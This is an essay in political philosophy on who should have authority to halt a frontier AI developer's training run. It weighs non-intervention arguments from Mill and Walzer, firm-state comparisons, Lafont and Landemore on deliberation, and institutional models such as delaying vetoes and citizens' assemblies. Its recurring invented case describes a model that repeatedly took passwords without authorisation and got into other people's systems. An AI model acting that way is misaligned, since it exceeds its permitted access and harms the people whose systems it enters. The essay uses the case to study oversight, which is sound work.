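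The Federal Reserve had the same problem in overseeing its own supervisors. Staff of its board helped supervise large banks and also graded the regional Reserve Banks' supervision. In 2022, they rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong", the highest grade. After the failure, the Federal Reserve's own staff conducted the first review in 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes that review's timeframe as expedited and its scope as limited. The staff review was still blunt about the supervisors' mistakes, so people can sometimes criticise their own institution. But the staff who wrote it had an obvious interest in where the blame fell, and Starling's alleged ties to Quarles show that hiring an outsider does not end suspicion of bias.

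## The developer as a self-governing community

Suppose the assessor is right about the password habit and willing to act on it. The company's engineers could still tell her that the decision is not hers to make, because they are building the model and have spent a week arguing about the logs among themselves. People say much the same to foreigners who want to reform their country, and political theorists of non-intervention defend that answer.

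### Why outsiders should leave a country alone

Mill's *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) argues that, as a rule, a free country may not help another people overthrow its own rulers. Mill thought that people learn to value and guard their freedom through a long struggle to win it, and that if a foreign army gave it to them, they would probably lose it to the next ambitious general. He would let a free country offer "the moral support of its opinion", but seldom more.

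The American political theorist Michael Walzer revived this argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and defended it against four critics in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980). He adds that foreigners have no direct experience of the conflicts and loyalties behind another country's government, so they should presume that the government fits the community, even if it is undemocratic.

To separate this point from the horrors of war, Walzer imagines that Algeria has become a repressive religious dictatorship with deep local roots, and that Sweden has a chemical that would painlessly turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat. Walzer prefers Swedish politics but thinks Sweden must not use the chemical, because Algeria's religion and politics have a value for Algerians that foreigners cannot override. Foreigners may still argue that the dictatorship is illegitimate, but Walzer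 writes that "only subjects or citizens can act on" such arguments.

Both writers allow exceptions. Mill accepts intervention in self-defence, to settle a deadlocked civil war, and to help a people held down by a foreign power. Walzer accepts it to help a nation fighting to break away, to counter another state's intervention, and to stop massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion. Mill also denies the rule's protection to peoples he calls "barbarians", an exclusion Walzer does not adopt.

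### The argument applied to a company

Mill and Walzer were writing about states, and the extension to an AI developer is not theirs. It might run as follows:

1. The people who make up a frontier developer form a community that deliberates about its own course, and its training runs are its internal affairs.
2. The members of such a community have a right to make its decisions, including bad ones.
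3. Outsiders know too little about the community to judge on its behalf.
4. Reforms that outsiders impose do not last, because the members have not come to want them.
5. None of the exceptions applies.
6. Outsiders may therefore offer the developer reasons, but they should not decide for it.

This would make the advisory role permanent. Better tests would not weaken the members' right to decide, so the company could continue its run even if the assessor were certain to be right.

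### Whether a company resembles a state

Political theorists who compare firms with states have mostly done so to argue for workplace democracy. In the "parallel-case" argument, whatever justifies democracy in a state also justifies it in a firm. *Firms, States, and Democracy* (González-Ricoy, 2014) gives this argument a qualified defence and applies it to two common objections: that employees lack the expertise to run a firm, and that only those who supply the capital should have a say. Democracies already let people vote who could not run a finance ministry, and they no longer restrict the vote to landowners.

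Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras (2016) consider six objections to comparing firms with states, including that workers consent to their jobs, that they can leave, and that firms are more fragile than states. They find none of them convincing.

Elizabeth Anderson's book *Private Government* (2017) compares the typical American workplace to a dictatorship. In her comparison, the chief executive rules, the workers do not choose the board that appoints him, and dismissal is the equivalent of exile. Singer (2017), in *Book Review*, finds this compelling but wonders whether gig work calls for new concepts of the firm. Similarly, when an AI developer pays contractors to write and grade training examples, they help make the model, but it is unclear whether they belong to the community that supposedly governs itself.

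Critics of the comparison reply that only a state may use physical force, that people choose their employer but not their country of birth, and that an employer controls much less of a person's life. Anderson answers the point about choice in *When the Market Was "Left"*, one of the lectures behind the book, observing that workers and employers look like equals only when a worker takes the job or leaves it, and that the worker takes orders in between.

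Her answer is more convincing for a warehouse worker than for a sought-after AI researcher, who may have another offer within a week. Being able to leave also weakens the case for non-intervention. Walzer would protect states from intervention because people need a political home in which their rights can be secure, but an engineer still has her country, her vote and her profession after a regulator halts her training run.

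Even if the comparison holds, it gives little support to a developer that wants to limit outside oversight. Landemore, Ferreras and Anderson use it to argue that managers should answer to more people. A chief executive who used it to keep regulators out would be claiming a government's freedom from foreign interference without accepting any of a government's duties to its citizens.

### Who decides inside the company

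The engineers in the invented case can argue about the logs as long as their managers let them, but they do not vote on the run. The chief executive decides, the directors can replace him, and the shareholders can usually replace the directors. The engineers' deliberation does not make the developer self-governing, just as a kingdom is not self-governing because the king's advisers deliberate, even though they often do it very well.

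That reply is not enough against Walzer, whose theory also protects kingdoms. A defender of the company could say that its staff accept the hierarchy, so its government fits its community. When OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023, they looked a little like a people rallying to its ruler. But they pressured the board by threatening to work elsewhere, which few peoples can do, and their loyalty to Altman doesn't show whether they would want to continue a particular training run.

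The presumption of fit also depends on how long a community has existed. Walzer describes a political community as a contract among the living, the dead and the unborn, which takes shape over generations. Anthropic was founded in 2021. Its staff may share strong convictions, perhaps stronger than those of most citizens, but they joined a business. Owners can sell, merge or close a business, whereas a government that sold its people to a neighbouring state would lose any claim to represent them.

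In *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, McMahan challenges Walzer's doctrine even for states, arguing that recognizing the different meanings of self-determination leads to a less rigid rule against intervention. If self-determination means that the members control their common life, a dictatorship has a weaker claim to be left alone than a democracy. By that standard, a conventional company has a weak claim, and a cooperative owned and run by its engineers would have a better one. But even the cooperative would be deciding about a model that could harm people who do not work there.

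### A company under public law

Unlike Walzer's foreigners, a regulator usually comes from inside the political community. A company exists because the law allows people to form one, hold property in its name and limit what they can lose. If an accident does more damage than the company is worth, the shareholders can lose their shares but do not normally have to pay the rest from their own savings. The public gives them that protection and can attach conditions to it.

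The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Private Government* quotes an earlier book by Christopher McMahon that treats government and management as parts of one "integrated system of social authority". On this view, a public order to halt the run comes from another part of a system the company already belongs to. State attorneys general changed how OpenAI governed itself when they obtained commitments from it about its safety decisions, but it would be odd to call that an invasion.

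This gives standing only to a public authority. An evaluator from METR has no right to command the engineers unless a law or a contract gives her one. A public authority's standing also has limits. The European Commission can set terms for a model that an American company sells in Europe, but it would need a further argument, probably about danger to Europeans, to halt a training run in Texas.

### What outsiders know and what lasts

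Walzer thinks foreigners cannot tell how much support a rebellion has, because most people in a civil war hide their views or back whoever controls their village. The assessor's question is easier because she has the logs and can count how often the model took passwords. Outsiders with a company's data can come close to the company's own answer, as METR did when it estimated Anthropic's progress.

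The overseer is more likely to misread the staff. Suppose an engineer tells her that his team will deal with the habit in the next stage of training. A colleague of five years might know that he always follows through, or that he said the same about the last two problems and nobody fixed them. Months at the company would help her tell which. Walzer's argument from ignorance is therefore a reason to give an overseer more access before she decides anything, which most developers would like less than being left alone.

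Mill's claim that imposed reforms do not last has some merit. A company that installs a monitor only because an inspector demanded it may stop reading the alerts once the inspector leaves. Thezvi complains that Anthropic keeps one safety framework for California's law and another "for real". If that is accurate, it is an example of this sort of compliance.

But Mill was thinking of a foreign army that eventually goes home, whereas a regulator can come back every month. Even foreign reforms sometimes last, as when West Germany and Japan kept the democratic constitutions they adopted under military occupation. A halt also doesn't need anyone's lasting support. An order to stop training for 14 days works as long as the machines stay idle for that time. Mill's objection is therefore stronger against ordering a company to care about safety than against ordering it to wait.

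### Harm outside the company

The non-intervention argument fails most clearly in its claim that the training run is an internal affair. Mill and Walzer defended a people's right to decide how it lives under its own government, but neither thought this right covered attacks on neighbours. The model in the invented case has already gained access to systems belonging to other people, who have no say in the company's decisions.

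Beaumont (2024), in *John Stuart Mill on the Suez Canal and the limits of self-defence*, reads Mill's essay together with *On Liberty*, published the same year. *On Liberty* sets out the harm principle, under which society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for that person's own good. Under this principle, an overseer could not halt the company's run to save shareholders from a foolish investment, but she could consider halting it to protect strangers. As Beaumont points out, preventing harm to others is necessary but not sufficient to justify force, so someone would still have to show that a halt would do more good than harm.

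The first half of Mill's essay, which Walzer sets aside, contains a warning for overseers. In 1854, the ruler of Egypt gave the French entrepreneur Ferdinand de Lesseps a concession to build a canal at Suez. Lord Palmerston, who became Britain's prime minister the next year, feared that France would use the canal to threaten British India, so he pressed the Ottoman sultan, Egypt's overlord, to veto it. John Roebuck, a member of parliament, objected that a French navy strong enough to use the canal against Britain could sail to India around the Cape of Good Hope anyway. Mill adopted Roebuck's argument and condemned Palmerston's policy.

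Roebuck was asking how much the canal would add to the existing danger. Anthropic raised the same question about the order against Claude Fable 5 when it said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. An overseer who wants to halt a training run should be able to answer that question. Beaumont, though, reads Mill as ruling out only "precautionary" preventive war, not every use of force before an attack. By Mill's standard, a remote fear of what a model might make possible would not justify a halt, but 40 logs of the model taking passwords are evidence of more than a remote danger.

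States also differ from developers in how they become dangerous. A government that fears an attack looks for signs that its neighbour intends one, such as threats or troops massing at the border. A developer can endanger strangers while wishing them well, so an overseer needs evidence about the model and the safeguards. The developer's good intentions should not reassure her much, even if everyone believes in them.

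### Everyone whom the decision affects

If harm to outsiders gives them a claim, perhaps they should share in the decision. Under the principle of affected interests, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle explains what seems wrong when a few thousand people in California decide on a risk to everyone else, but it is hard to apply.

In 2007, Robert Goodin identified a problem with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Nobody can list the people affected until they know what the decision is, and that depends partly on who takes part. If the company continues its training run, the people affected include the owners of any computers the model breaks into. If it stops, they include patients whom the finished model might have helped. Goodin concluded that the principle, taken seriously, has to include everyone whom any possible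 decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

One response is to give people power in proportion to what they have at stake. Suppose that a halt would cost the 6,000 employees who own the company $500,000 each, or $3 billion in total. Continuing carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost 100 million outsiders $10,000 each, so each outsider has an expected loss of $100. An employee has 5,000 times as much at stake as an outsider, but the outsiders together have $10 billion at stake, so they would get about 77% of the say. The employees would get the other 23%, which is a substantial share but not enough to win. These shares leave out whatever the outsiders would gain from the model, which would give some of them a reason to side with the employees.

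Another response is that being affected by a decision is not enough to earn a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman choosing which of four suitors to marry. Her choice will affect all four, perhaps for life, but none of them gets a vote. Likewise, a rival that might lose half its customers to a developer's better model has no right to block the release. A hospital whose records the model might steal has a much stronger claim to a say, because the developer would be exposing it to a wrong and not just to competition.

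This narrows the kinds of interest that count, but with a frontier model it may not reduce the number of people much, since almost any hospital could be the victim. Some theorists would instead give a say only to people who must obey a decision. That would exclude the hospital because it doesn't have to obey, which seems a poor reason to ignore the danger to its patients.

Outsiders can be protected without giving everyone in the world a vote. The law could make the company liable for all but the largest accidents and forbid it from deciding alone to take certain risks. People could then have their say through the legislators who write that law, or through bodies such as citizens' assemblies and second chambers. The assessor would still not be their representative, because they did not choose the assessor.

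### Reasons for restraint

Some of the reasons behind the non-intervention argument still bear on how an overseer should behave, even though the argument gives a company no right to be left alone. Walzer discusses Nicaragua, where rebels lost a campaign against the Somoza dictatorship in 1978 and won another in 1979. Between the two, they brought more groups into their movement, which required them to commit to the kind of government they would set up. Walzer argues that if a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, it would have cut this bargaining short and chosen the new government together with the rebels it favoured.

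Something similar can happen inside a developer. Suppose five engineers agree with the assessor about the password habit and are slowly winning over their colleagues. If an order to halt arrives on Tuesday, the argument may become one between the company and an interfering outsider, and the five may look disloyal. If she gives the company until Friday, the engineers might persuade the head of training to pause the run himself. He would then understand why it was paused and might look for the same habit in the next model.

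Three days is a reasonable time to wait for that if the model is in a secure test environment, but it could be far too long if the model is still getting into other people's systems. Waiting also helps only if the five can speak without losing their jobs. Foreigners can do little for dissidents in a dictatorship without breaching its sovereignty, but a legislature can protect an engineer who talks to an assessor, and the company would have no good grounds to complain of interference.

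Mill's exception for deadlocked civil wars suggests another modest role for overseers. He thought neighbouring powers could demand that the two sides stop fighting and reach a fair compromise. If a developer's safety and training teams cannot agree and the directors are split, an overseer could impose a short pause and require the teams to settle on a test that would decide the matter. This would make them finish their own deliberation, though the pause would still delay the company's work.

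If she does have to order a halt, respect for the engineers' knowledge is a reason to leave the remedy to them. She could require that the model take unauthorised passwords in fewer than 1% of a fresh sample of logs, on tests the engineers have not seen, and let them work out how to achieve this. They might find a fix she would not have thought of. Leaving the fix to them also keeps responsibility with the developer, which matters for the practical reasons already given.

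There is also reason to distrust whoever intervenes. McMahan writes that a state that intervenes for a good reason is still almost certain to exploit its advantage in ways that harm the other state. His point adds to the earlier worry that officials would use power over training runs to demand favours. So the burden of proof should fall on the overseer, who should have to publish her reasons and ask for no more than the danger requires. But the company cannot answer her evidence just by saying that the run is its own business, because the people whose passwords the model took never agreed to leave the matter to it.

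## The public as the deliberating body

The country around the company in the invented case is a polity, even though the company itself may not be. In this second version of the comparison, it is for the public to decide how to develop AI, and overseers matter because they help the public decide. Amodei makes this connection briefly in his September essay. He wants to slow down mainly to give researchers time to make models safe, but he adds that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation. Having a say can mean having a chance to be heard or a share in the decision, and each would need a quite different kind of overseer.

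### Deliberating and deciding

Deliberating means exchanging reasons about what to do, while deciding means settling it. A jury does both. Ancient Athens divided the work between a council of 500, drawn by lot, which set the agenda, and an assembly where anyone could speak and everyone present could vote. The political theorist Daniela Cammack points out, in a symposium introduced by Mansbridge, that the Greek word for deliberating, *bouleuesthai*, implied coming to a decision.

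Public argument about frontier AI mostly doesn't lead to a decision. If the assessor published her 40 logs, journalists and legislators could debate them for weeks while the company carried on training. The US government, by contrast, decided on its order against Claude Fable 5 with very little deliberation. Officials acted within about a day and held no review across departments.

A constitutional monarch, a second chamber and a citizens' assembly each combine deliberating and deciding differently, and each is a possible model for AI oversight.

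### The right to warn

In *The English Constitution* (1867), Bagehot wrote that the British monarch had three rights: "the right to be consulted, the right to encourage, the right to warn". He thought a wise king would want no others. Such a king would tell his minister that the responsibility was the minister's, give his reasons against the plan, and then support whatever the minister chose. Bagehot thought the king might not always change the minister's course, but "would always trouble his mind".

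An assessor with these rights could not stop the run, but the company would have to tell her about it in advance. Bagehot's monarch could complain if ministers failed to tell her of a great act "while it is still possible that it may not be done". A developer under the same rule would consult the assessor before each large step, such as OpenAI's restart of its evaluations in July 2026.

Proposals for AI oversight rarely discuss the right to encourage, but it could be useful. A director who wants to halt an expensive run might persuade shareholders more easily if a respected outsider had publicly called the halt sensible.

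Bagehot also expected a long reign to make the monarch a better adviser, because she could remind a minister of a similar policy that had gone badly fourteen years earlier. An assessor who had watched six training runs at three companies could offer similar reminders to an engineer who had seen two. Leicht suggests rotating assessors to stop them becoming too friendly with their hosts, but this would lose some of that memory.

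The monarch is a poor model for informing the public, though, because her advice is secret. Bagehot thought that mystery kept the Crown respected, but he admitted that people cannot judge what they do not know about. Similarly, a private warning from an assessor might trouble the chief executive, but the public could not discuss it. Queen Victoria was also more than an adviser. In a memorandum about her foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, she mentioned her constitutional right to dismiss him if he altered a measure after she had approved it.

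### The power to delay

Until 1911, the House of Lords, Britain's unelected second chamber, could block bills from the elected House of Commons. The Parliament Act of that year let it only delay most bills, by up to two years, and the *Parliament Act 1949* cut the maximum delay to one year. As the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* explains, the Commons can now override the Lords by passing the same bill in two successive sessions, which in practice takes at least 13 months. The Lords can delay bills that deal only with tax and spending for just one month.

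Only seven ordinary bills have become law in this way. The procedure has more influence than that number suggests, because the Lords see little point in defeating a bill that will return a year later. On three other occasions, they gave in when the Commons brought a bill back.

A delaying veto therefore favours whoever can tolerate the wait. A developer facing a 14-day delay might just wait, unless the delay gave someone else time to act. The board could meet, legislators could question the company, or a second evaluator could repeat the tests.

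A law on AI could borrow some details of the procedure the Commons uses to override the Lords. The Commons has to bring back essentially the same bill, apart from updates and any changes the Lords made, so it cannot use the procedure to pass something the Lords have never seen. Likewise, a developer could be allowed, after the delay, to carry out the plan the assessor examined, with or without her changes, but not a new plan. The Speaker of the Commons certifies that a bill has met the conditions, and an official could do the same for a training run. An urgent security fix could get a shorter delay, as bills on tax and spending do.

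The House of Lords can only delay most bills, but it keeps a full veto over any bill that would extend a parliament beyond five years. Such a bill would take away voters' chance to remove a government that had abused its majority. Publishing a model's weights similarly takes away everyone's chance to correct the decision later. A law could follow the same pattern by letting overseers delay most decisions and veto only irreversible ones.

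### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly usually has around 100 or 150 people, chosen by lot to resemble the population. They hear evidence, deliberate over several weekends and vote on recommendations, which the government can normally reject.

Such an assembly would be a bad way to decide what 40 logs mean. It could do better with a broader question, such as how much risk of a major accident the country should accept to get useful medical research a year sooner. An advisory assembly would send its answer to the legislature, while a binding one would set the risk limit itself and a regulator would apply it to particular runs.

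### Lafont and Landemore

In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, the philosopher Lafont (2020) opposes letting small deliberating bodies make binding decisions for everyone else. People must obey the law, so in a democracy they should be able to see themselves as its authors. They don't have to vote on every law, but they need some reason to expect that whoever decides shares their interests, values and aims. Without such a reason, they would be obeying decisions that could as easily go against their values as with them, which Lafont calls blind deference.

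An assembly drawn by lot may not avoid this problem, even though it resembles the population. Its members often change their minds after weeks of evidence, while the rest of the public hears little of it. If the assembly then splits 60 to 40, a person outside it cannot tell which side she would have joined, and she cannot vote the members out. Lafont thinks this matters much less when the assembly only advises.

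The public's agreement to the arrangement and its power to end it do not solve the problem either. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont compares this to citizens who hand every decision to a dictator but keep the right to change their minds later. They chose the arrangement freely, but they do not govern themselves while it lasts.

Hélène Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) offers a reply. Landemore would make assemblies drawn by lot central to government, partly because elections give power to an unrepresentative few. People outside the assemblies could put questions on the agenda, contribute through an online platform, and vote on central issues in a referendum. She also argues that people can represent others without winning an election. Cammack agrees that Athenians saw councillors drawn by lot as acting on behalf of the whole city.

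Ethan Leib, another contributor to the symposium, asks how requiring an assembly only to explain itself can replace voters' power to remove their representatives. *On blind deference in Open Democracy* argues that people outside the assembly do not gain control over its decisions by authorising the lottery, having an equal chance of selection, or being able to volunteer for other forums. Referendums give them more control, but a country can hold only a limited number, so most of the assembly's decisions would still bind people who had never considered them.

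### Experts with a veto

Expert overseers look even worse than an assembly by this standard, because they are few and do not resemble the population. But Lafont's argument is compatible with some expert vetoes. A citizen who cannot read a training log can defer to an assessor without doing so blindly if she has reason to think the assessor is pursuing aims she shares.

In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), Lafont gives the example of interest rates, which experts may set as long as citizens have first set the goals, such as preventing high unemployment and inflation. In the pandemic, by contrast, doctors and economists could explain the choices, but they had no right to decide for everyone else which economic risks were worth taking to save lives.

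An assessor's decision to halt a run involves both kinds of judgment. Suppose she and the chief engineer agree that the run has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, which a halt would prevent. Halting is worthwhile if a disaster would be 100 times as bad as a halt, as in the earlier example, but not if it would be only 20 times as bad. So even if they agree about everything the model might do, they could disagree about whether to halt the run.

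If a legislature had set the threshold for a halt, the assessor's veto would resemble a central bank's power over interest rates. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have more discretion, because it has to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Lafont's argument is therefore an objection to giving experts broad discretion, but a much weaker objection to a narrow veto.

Lafont accepts that supreme courts can have strong powers, partly because the losing side can use the reasons in their rulings to reopen the argument later. An overseer who publishes the reasons for a veto or other order would give the company and the public a similar way to reopen the argument.

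Tests can also build in value judgments, even if the overseer has no power. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that policymakers and companies often talk about AI evaluations as if they were technical standards, which experts agree on through an established process. Many evaluations have no such process, and the companies that sell AI help design them. Hugging Face offered a leaderboard on which users could tick boxes to test models for "Ethics" and "Fairness". Someone had to decide what counted as ethical, but a score can make that decision look like a measurement.

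Legislators and customers may be deferring blindly even to an assessor who can only advise, if they accept her verdict that a model is safe without asking what she counted as safe. Lafont raises the same objection to referendum voters who follow an assembly's recommendation without examining its reasons.

### Developers deciding alone

The public has no more reason to expect that a chief executive shares its values than that an assessor does. Lafont touches on this when she writes that research should follow priorities citizens can endorse, not ones set by market forces, though she says the topic is too big to treat properly there.

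A developer could reply that Lafont's argument is about coercion. A halt is coercive because the company has to obey it, while a company that trains a model isn't giving orders to anyone. On this reading, the argument is a bigger problem for a regulator than for a developer.

This overlooks the hospital whose records the model might steal. The hospital cannot send someone to switch off the data centre, because the law protects the company's property. Since the law already forces the hospital to live with the risk, the public owes it a reason, just as it owes the engineers a reason for a halt. The hospital can make this complaint without claiming that everyone affected by a decision should share in making it.

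If legislators had debated the risk and chosen to leave training decisions to developers, the company could claim some public authority for continuing. If they had not considered the question, their silence would be little evidence of what the public wants. Lafont's argument is about equally strong against a developer and an overseer if either decides for everyone how much danger is acceptable.

### What governments did with the advice

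The French climate convention shows that the share of proposals a government is said to have adopted can depend heavily on who counts them. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people drawn by lot produced 149 proposals for cutting France's emissions fairly. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". He set three aside and accepted the other 146, or 98%. In 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up only about 10% as the convention wrote them. The members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

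Much of the gap comes from proposals that the government adopted in a weaker form. The convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. Anyone could see the difference because the convention had published a specific figure. If an assessor recommends something as vague as "stronger monitoring", the company can easily claim that it complied.

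Briey and Minsart describe the French members' role as more than advisory but less than legislative. Macron's promise had led people to expect more than advice, but the members had no way to enforce that promise. Developers risk causing the same disappointment if they promise evaluators an important role without saying what will follow from the evaluators' findings.

Ireland left the final decision to voters. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair backed same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted on the question supported allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

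This comes close to what Lafont wants, because a small group deliberated and then the whole country debated and decided. But people mostly remember the successes. The first convention also recommended lowering the voting age to 16, and the government never held the referendum. In 2024, voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of another assembly's work, although the government had changed the wording. Irish opinion on marriage and abortion was shifting anyway, so the results cannot be credited entirely to the assemblies.

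Cohen also argues that elected institutions authorised the French experiment and the others Landemore discusses, so these experiments show little about how an assembly would work without elected politicians behind it.

British select committees are a closer match for a permanent overseer. These groups of backbench members of parliament examine government departments, question ministers and publish recommendations. The government is expected to answer within two months but does not have to comply. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell traced what happened to the recommendations that seven committees made between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40% of them, and a similar share took effect. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often, but around a third of those for significant policy change also succeeded.

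These rates are well below those reported for Meta's Oversight Board and the NTSB, but researchers, rather than the committees themselves, counted the successes, and they separated large requests from small ones. The one-third figure is the more encouraging for an adviser because it covers recommendations for changes a government might not have wanted to make, though some of those changes would probably have happened anyway.

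Benton and Russell also found that committees had influence that adoption rates don't measure. Committees drew attention to neglected problems and brought evidence together, and officials sometimes changed a plan because they dreaded defending it before a committee. An assessor could have that effect on a developer if staff knew she would see the plan and could question them about it in public. But ministers have reasons to take a select committee seriously that a chief executive may not have with an outside assessor, because the committee belongs to a parliament that can bring down the government.

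### Reasons and replies

The parts of this comparison that work best for AI do not require the overseer to have power over the run. She can publish her evidence and reasoning so that others can find mistakes. The company can answer in public, as British ministers do. If several evaluators examine the same run and disagree, each can record its dissent, as judges do when a court is split.

Dissent is also useful later. An assessor who loses the argument about the password habit can return to the board if a later checkpoint still shows it, and the engineers can do the same if they turn out to be right.

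Mansbridge suggests judging a deliberative body partly by its effects on the larger system around it. By that standard, a report that the company ignores could still be very valuable if it leads a legislature to set a threshold for the next run. A confidential report that leads the company to change one run does less for the public, though it may do more for safety that month.

### Secrets, time and votes

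Unlike a bill before parliament, a developer's training logs are closed to almost everyone outside the company. If the assessor can publish only her conclusion, the public has to take her word for it, which is a reason not to let her impose that conclusion on the company. But secrecy also weakens the developer's claim to decide, because the developer relies on the same logs and may publish even less about them. A judge or a few legislators could examine the evidence in private, though the rest of the public would then have to trust them.

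Public deliberation is also slow. The Irish abortion assembly first met in October 2016, 19 months before the referendum, and the French climate law came nearly two years after the convention's first session. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for could be enough for a similar process. The roughly four-month delay that Gould and Bostock calculated for a 60-day waiting period would be too short, as would the seven weeks left in the invented run. The public can set a threshold before a run begins, but it cannot deliberate about each checkpoint, so someone will have to act without waiting for it. A developer can cite this to argue for leaving the decision to its engineers, while an overseer can cite it to argue for a short delay so that elected officials can look at the evidence.

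Nobody elected the overseers, and the companies under review pay some of them. This is a serious objection to giving them a veto, but it does little to justify leaving decisions to the company's own directors, who are also unelected and have even more reason to favour the company. An overseer appointed and paid by a legislature would be more accountable to the public, but also more exposed to political pressure.

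In Ireland, people who had argued bitterly about abortion could at least vote in the same referendum. No vote includes everyone a frontier model might affect. People in India have no vote when an American agency halts a training run or an American company continues one. International agreements could give their government some say, but they usually take much longer to reach than a training run takes to finish.

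Voters who lose can normally try again, which makes it easier for them to accept the result. A disaster caused by a model could take away that chance, which is a strong reason to let someone stop an irreversible step before the public has finished arguing about it. But delay can do permanent harm too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If a halt of several years held back a cure like that, lifting it would not help the patients who had already died. A two-week halt would carry much less of that risk and could still give elected officials time to read the 40 logs.
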